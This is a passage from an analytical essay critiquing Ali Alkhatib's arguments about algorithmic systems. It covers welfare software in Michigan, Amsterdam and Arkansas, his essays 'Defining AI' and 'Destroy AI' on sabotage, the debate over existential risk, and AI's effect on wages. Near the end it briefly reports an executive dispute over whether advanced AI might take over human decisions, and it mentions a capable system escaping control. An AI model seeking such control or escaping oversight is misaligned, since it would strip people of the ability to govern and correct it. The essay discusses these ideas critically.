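Vaccination programmes and welfare benefits depend on simplification too. A clinic can send reminders because it has reduced each child to a date of birth and a list of doses. Raso and Adelmant (2024) note that bureaucracies have for centuries used tools such as census tracts and passports to turn the world into usable information. *High Modernism made our world*, an essay on Scott, calls him a critic of impersonal systems that modern society depends on.

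Alkhatib accepts much of this. In *digital forests*, he stresses that simplifying is fine and perhaps necessary, and that the harm comes from reshaping the world to match the simplification. But vaccination campaigns and benefits with income limits also reshape the world, so his distinction doesn't separate good systems from bad ones.

A better test, from a passage of the paper that Horning quotes, is whether "the people most affected" can challenge the map. A parent can tell the clinic that a child has already had a dose, but in Michigan many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money. On this reading, the theory is more about unaccountable power than about AI, and it applies equally to a paper form that nobody is allowed to question.

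Scott thought simplification led to catastrophe only when combined with great confidence in planning, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist. Alkhatib warns that unchecked AI could weaken civil society and encourage authoritarian rule. But where courts and newspapers still function, Scott's theory suggests that the failures will be smaller and that people will eventually stop them, as they did in Michigan.

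The lack of a failure rate is a harder objection to answer. In the paper's abstract, which he reprints in *This list might not be comprehensive*, Alkhatib claims that powerful algorithmic systems have a "structural tendency" to cause tremendous harm. His examples are systems that failed. Without a count of the systems that work tolerably well, nobody can tell whether the tendency affects half of them all or one in a hundred. It would help to compare similar software in settings where people can leave or object and settings where they cannot. If Alkhatib is right, errors should last longer where people cannot.

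His abstract instead ends by recommending that people deny power to algorithmic systems. According to VentureBeat, the paper also follows AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri's advice to ask whether a system shifts power rather than whether it meets a numerical definition of fairness.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam took the numerical approach with unusual care. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check, a model the city had developed to pick out welfare applications that needed checking for possible fraud or error. The city hoped the model would be fairer than its caseworkers. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. Its developers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, much as in Alkhatib's wealth example.

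Tests showed that the model still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers changed how much weight different past cases had in the training data, which greatly reduced the gap. When the city tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, without being better at finding the ones that deserved investigation. The city ended the project.

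The pilot supports Alkhatib's warning that removing bias before launch is not enough, but it gives less support to his explanation. The bias changed within months, too soon for an institution to lose touch with people who couldn't leave. A more likely cause is that the new applicants differed from the old cases. The bias against Dutch nationals also does not match his expectation that errors fall mainly on people outside the default, although everyone in the pilot was poor enough to need welfare.

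Ordinary oversight also worked, since the city measured the errors and stopped before adopting the model permanently. Decisions stayed with the caseworkers whose judgement the city had hoped to improve, and they have the same power over applicants as before. But the city had run the Smart Check pilot even though a council representing welfare recipients opposed it. The city stopped because of the results, and if they had been good, it could have adopted the model despite the council's objections.

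## AI as a political project, and the case for destroying it

By 2024 Alkhatib had largely given up on repairing algorithmic systems, and two essays on his website explain what he wanted instead. *Destroy AI*, dated 24 June 2024, defends people who sabotage or evade such systems. The later essay, *Defining AI*, had appeared by 10 December, when the blog A Working Library quoted it. It explains what he means by AI, and his case for destroying AI depends a good deal on that definition.

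### Defining AI by its use

Alkhatib calls AI a political artifact "through and through", an "ideological project" that moves authority from individuals to "centralized structures of power". Most definitions of AI describe a kind of software, but on his view, how a program works doesn't determine whether it counts as AI. He compares handguns with stun guns, which people class together because of what they are for, even though one fires bullets and the other gives electric shocks. By mechanism, a handgun has more in common with the cartridge-powered nail guns that builders use on concrete.

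In *Defining, with Ali Alkhatib*, Hogan (2025) interviewed him about the essay and asked whether only computer scientists should get to define AI. One good reason to want another kind of definition is that a technical one could easily miss Michigan's benefits software, which needed only arithmetic to accuse people of fraud. Lawmakers have also struggled to define AI. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) examined 100 official definitions and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would treat a sundial as AI, and another third had no definition.

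But how a tool works can matter a great deal to the person it is used on. Police carry stun guns so that they can stop people without shooting them. Similarly, a lawyer can read a fixed rule and show a court where it goes wrong, but can't do the same with a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers and no such rule.

A law can take account of both AI's technical properties and its social purpose. Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, argues for a definition that covers both. The European Union's AI Act does something similar in two steps. It defines AI technically, then puts heavier duties on particular uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a public benefit.

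### Whether the definition assumes its conclusion

The political theorist Langdon Winner made a more modest claim in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He thought that some technologies require a certain kind of authority, as an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, and that in other cases people choose a design that favours one side of a dispute. For example, in the 1880s Cyrus McCormick's factory in Chicago installed moulding machines that unskilled men could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but they helped the company break the skilled workers' union before it abandoned them after three years.

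Winner's approach requires evidence about each machine, and even he could get the evidence wrong. His most famous example was a set of bridges on Long Island that Robert Moses supposedly built low to keep out buses and the poor people who rode them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that buses were banned from those roads anyway.

Alkhatib defines AI as something that takes authority away from people, so no example could count against the claim that it does. If someone objects that a particular program gives people more control over their lives, a defender of the definition can answer that the program is therefore not AI. If "AI" has its usual meaning, which includes chatbots and translation software, the claim could be false and needs evidence. The essay is persuasive partly because it treats the claim as true by definition while applying it to everything people usually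 call AI.

Alkhatib's definition is hard to apply to AI that helps individuals. A blind person who uses an app to read medicine labels aloud needs less help from neighbours but now depends on a company, which can raise the price or withdraw the app. Whether she has gained or lost autonomy depends on which change matters more to her. Alkhatib told Analytics India Magazine that he does not reject "everything technological", so he presumably allows for such cases, but his definition doesn't make clear how to classify them.

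Alkhatib is more convincing when he complains that projects to "democratize" AI often just sell it. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish wider use of AI from wider participation in its development, profits and governance. A cheap chatbot widens use but leaves governance with the company. Alkhatib also distrusts open-source projects, which he accuses of creating small fiefdoms. But people who run a downloaded model on their own computers have more control, because they can keep using it whatever its developer later decides.

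The linguist Emily Bender, another severe critic of the industry, avoids the problem by refusing to define AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes the term as marketing for a collection of unrelated technologies, from chess programs to software that predicts the shapes of proteins. If she is right, it is hard to see how they could all belong to one political project. She overstates how separate they are, since a single language model can now translate, write code and describe photographs, but sharing a technique doesn't show that they share a political aim.

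A Working Library offers a more useful reading, comparing the essay to the physicist Ursula Franklin's idea of technology as a practice. Franklin was interested in both the machines people use and how they organise work. She contrasted crafts in which one person controls the whole process with work that managers divide into steps. A translator might use a language model for a first draft and then decide the wording of every sentence. An agency might use the same model to produce the translation and pay the translator a lower rate to correct it. On this reading, we should ask whether each use of AI fits Alkhatib's definition, and some uses may not.

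### The moral case for sabotage

Alkhatib writes in *Destroy AI* that there may be no good reason to "unpack a whole case" for its idea, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct. Some algorithmic systems exist to facilitate violence. Making them fairer or more transparent doesn't change that purpose, so reform cannot make them humane for the people they subjugate. Researchers who design systems for a living are badly placed to see this, because their field is committed to designing more of them. A system should therefore exist only if there is a "compelling affirmative case" for it, and people may destroy it if there isn't.

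His examples of violence are systems that separate families, bomb schools and neighbourhoods, force people out of their homes or deny them medical care. He also counts the deskilling of creative workers and damage to the environment as harms. He accuses CHI and FAccT, the main conference on fairness in algorithms, of failing to respond to any of this or to "a genocide in which we are collectively implicated", apparently a reference to the war in Gaza.

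The argument against repair is strongest in military targeting. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Abraham's sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, although they knew the software was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If Abraham's account is right, a lower error rate would spare some people, but it might also make officers more willing to bomb whoever the software marked.

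The demand for an affirmative case is less radical than it sounds, because regulators already ask drug companies to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. But a drug regulator publishes its standard and hears the company's evidence, while Alkhatib does not say who would judge an algorithmic system or how. He also wants the threat of destruction to be "credible", but a threat can make an institution improve its software only if people will spare software that passes the test. He does not repeat that condition when he urges readers to "actively undermine and sabotage systems".

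Alkhatib also does not rank the forms of resistance. He praises Glaze, a University of Chicago project that helps artists protect their pictures from imitation by image generators. Protecting one's own pictures needs much less justification than damaging a computer that other people depend on.

The podcast Tech Won't Save Us describes its episode *Maybe We Should Destroy AI w/ Ali Alkhatib* (26 December 2024) as being about why it "sometimes" makes sense for people to destroy AI systems "that are harming them". This is narrower because it limits the right to people the system harms, but the wording is the show's. In the interview with Analytics India Magazine, apparently from early 2024, Alkhatib wanted society to stop companies from selling decisions that lead to airstrikes or keep people from opportunities, which a legislature could do with a ban.

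John Rawls restricted civil disobedience to public, nonviolent acts by people who accept the legal consequences. Sabotage is usually secret, so it fails this test. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that secret or forceful resistance to serious injustice can also be justified, but she still expects resisters to consider other people's interests. An argument for sabotage along these lines would have to show that milder methods had failed and that the harm to bystanders would not be too great.

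Alkhatib instead cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal, and workers had few other ways to put pressure on an employer. The Luddites often spared the machines of employers who paid the customary rates. That supports Alkhatib's idea of a credible threat, but Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the movement was over within a few years.

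### Courts, audits and the people who depend on a system

Alkhatib asks designers whether a system that is dismantling someone's life "must be fixed" or "must be destroyed". Amsterdam took a third option with its welfare model, testing it and then dropping it. Courts can also stop a system, as one did in Arkansas.

In 2016 Arkansas began using software to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge in 2018. The software cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal aid lawyers found that it had not handled cerebral palsy correctly. In 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using it because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change.

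Sabotage could have hurt Dobbs, who needed the state to keep paying for her care. If somebody had disabled the software without arranging another way to allocate hours, she might have lost the 32 hours she still had. Healthcare and welfare systems usually distribute help as well as deny it, which is the main weakness in the claim that they exist to facilitate violence. That claim is more plausible for software that only chooses targets.

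But legal remedies can be very slow. Michigan's software made its fraud findings between 2013 and 2015, and a court did not approve a $20 million settlement until 2024. Some of the accused went bankrupt in the meantime. People in that position could reasonably say they had tried the proper channels. A stronger remedy would be to suspend automated penalties during appeals, which would protect people while they wait without cutting off anyone's benefits.

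Audits and appeals also depend on the authorities obeying the result. Where a government uses software to persecute a minority and controls the courts, Alkhatib's case is much stronger. *Destroy AI* barely distinguishes this situation from that of a democracy with a badly run welfare office.

### Probabilities of doom and the distraction argument

Alkhatib has written little directly about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. His clearest remark is in *Destroy AI*, where he complains that "grifters and con artists making up 'probabilities of doom'" have taken over academic spaces. He shows contempt for such forecasts and the people who make them, but he does not argue that extinction is impossible or unlikely, or discuss the technical reasons for thinking that a very capable system might escape control.

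Some rules for advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. In *Defining AI*, Alkhatib calls this threshold arbitrary because much smaller systems already do enormous harm. He is right that it would miss the Michigan software. But it is meant to identify the few models powerful enough to create new dangers, and a legislature can regulate benefits software separately.

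Alkhatib makes a version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He says the conferences "welcomed the nonsense in" to avoid facing their own part in war and surveillance. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes the broader objection that a focus on long-term risk avoids democratic questions that technology can't settle. Alkhatib might well agree, but the argument is AlgorithmWatch's.

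Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry.

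Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, examined whether that spring's surge of interest in extinction risk from AI had drawn attention away from present harms. He looked at new policies, internet searches, the online followings of AI ethicists and donations to groups that work on present harms, and found little sign that attention or money had fallen. He considered none of this evidence conclusive, and he published the post on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom prioritize existential risk.

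Neither study measures what Alkhatib was complaining about. People can read a headline in a survey without giving anything up, but conference sessions and university posts are limited, so one subject can displace another. Counting papers and grants on each subject before and after 2023 would be a more direct test. The evidence on public opinion does make it harder to claim that warnings about extinction have made people in general care less about discrimination or lost jobs.

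### Worse work for less money

Alkhatib's more developed criticism of hype concerns work. He told Analytics India Magazine that managers would use generative AI to "push human-like work of worse quality, more quickly, for less money", and that they would always be able to threaten workers with it. A machine can give managers bargaining power even when it does the work badly. McCormick used moulding machines to break a union even though they made poor castings.

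Suppose a worker's output is worth $40 an hour to an employer. Replacement software costs $5 an hour, and its poorer output is worth only $25, so using it would leave the employer $20. The employer will therefore pay the worker no more than $20. If the software improves until its output is worth $35, the limit falls:

- Weaker software: $40 − ($25 − $5) = $20 an hour
- Better software: $40 − ($35 − $5) = $10 an hour

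The employer may never install the software, because the threat alone lowers the wage. But a worker who could earn $30 elsewhere can ignore it, so its effect also depends on how many other employers can make the same threat.

Evidence on quality from the period when Alkhatib was speaking is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 customer service agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and customers asked to speak to a manager less often. But the payments company Klarna, which had boasted that its chatbot did the work of hundreds of agents, began hiring people again in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality.

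"Worse quality" is out of date as a general description of AI in 2026. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September and was speeding up development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's business depends on that code, so it has little reason to accept bad work. Other employers can still use AI carelessly, but they are increasingly able to use it well.

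Better software doesn't refute the claim about power, and in the example above it makes the threat more effective. In an interview about the Luddites, the journalist Brian Merchant describes the same problem, with bosses using new technology as leverage to deskill workers (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). Critics who rest their case on AI being useless will find it harder to make this point about power as the models improve.

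### Who would be in charge

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued in public about who should make decisions, a dispute that bears on Alkhatib's claim that AI moves authority towards the centre. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on a debate over whether people should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, the report said that some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against such a handover.

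Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reported that Amodei also accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. In *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, Constantin (2026) adds that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

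The dispute supports Alkhatib's view that AI is a political matter, since these executives were arguing about authority. It gives less support to the idea that AI is a single ideological project, because they disagreed and none of them publicly defended a handover. But public statements are weak evidence of what a company will do, and all of these companies profit when customers delegate more work to their models.

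The executives were also discussing a different concern, whether power might pass from humans to AI, while Alkhatib is worried about power passing from most people to the institutions that run AI. A company whose executives make every important decision could keep humans in control and still leave its users with no say. Amodei at least recognises this problem when he appeals to democratic processes, though he doesn't say what those processes would be able to stop.

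Amodei opposed letting AI govern, but thought that giving it more freedom in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug was clearly desirable in many cases. That distinction is hard to apply to the systems Alkhatib has studied. Checking one claim for unemployment benefits looks like a task, but by Lipsky's reasoning, whoever checks all of them is making the state's policy. Michigan's software in effect made policy this way.
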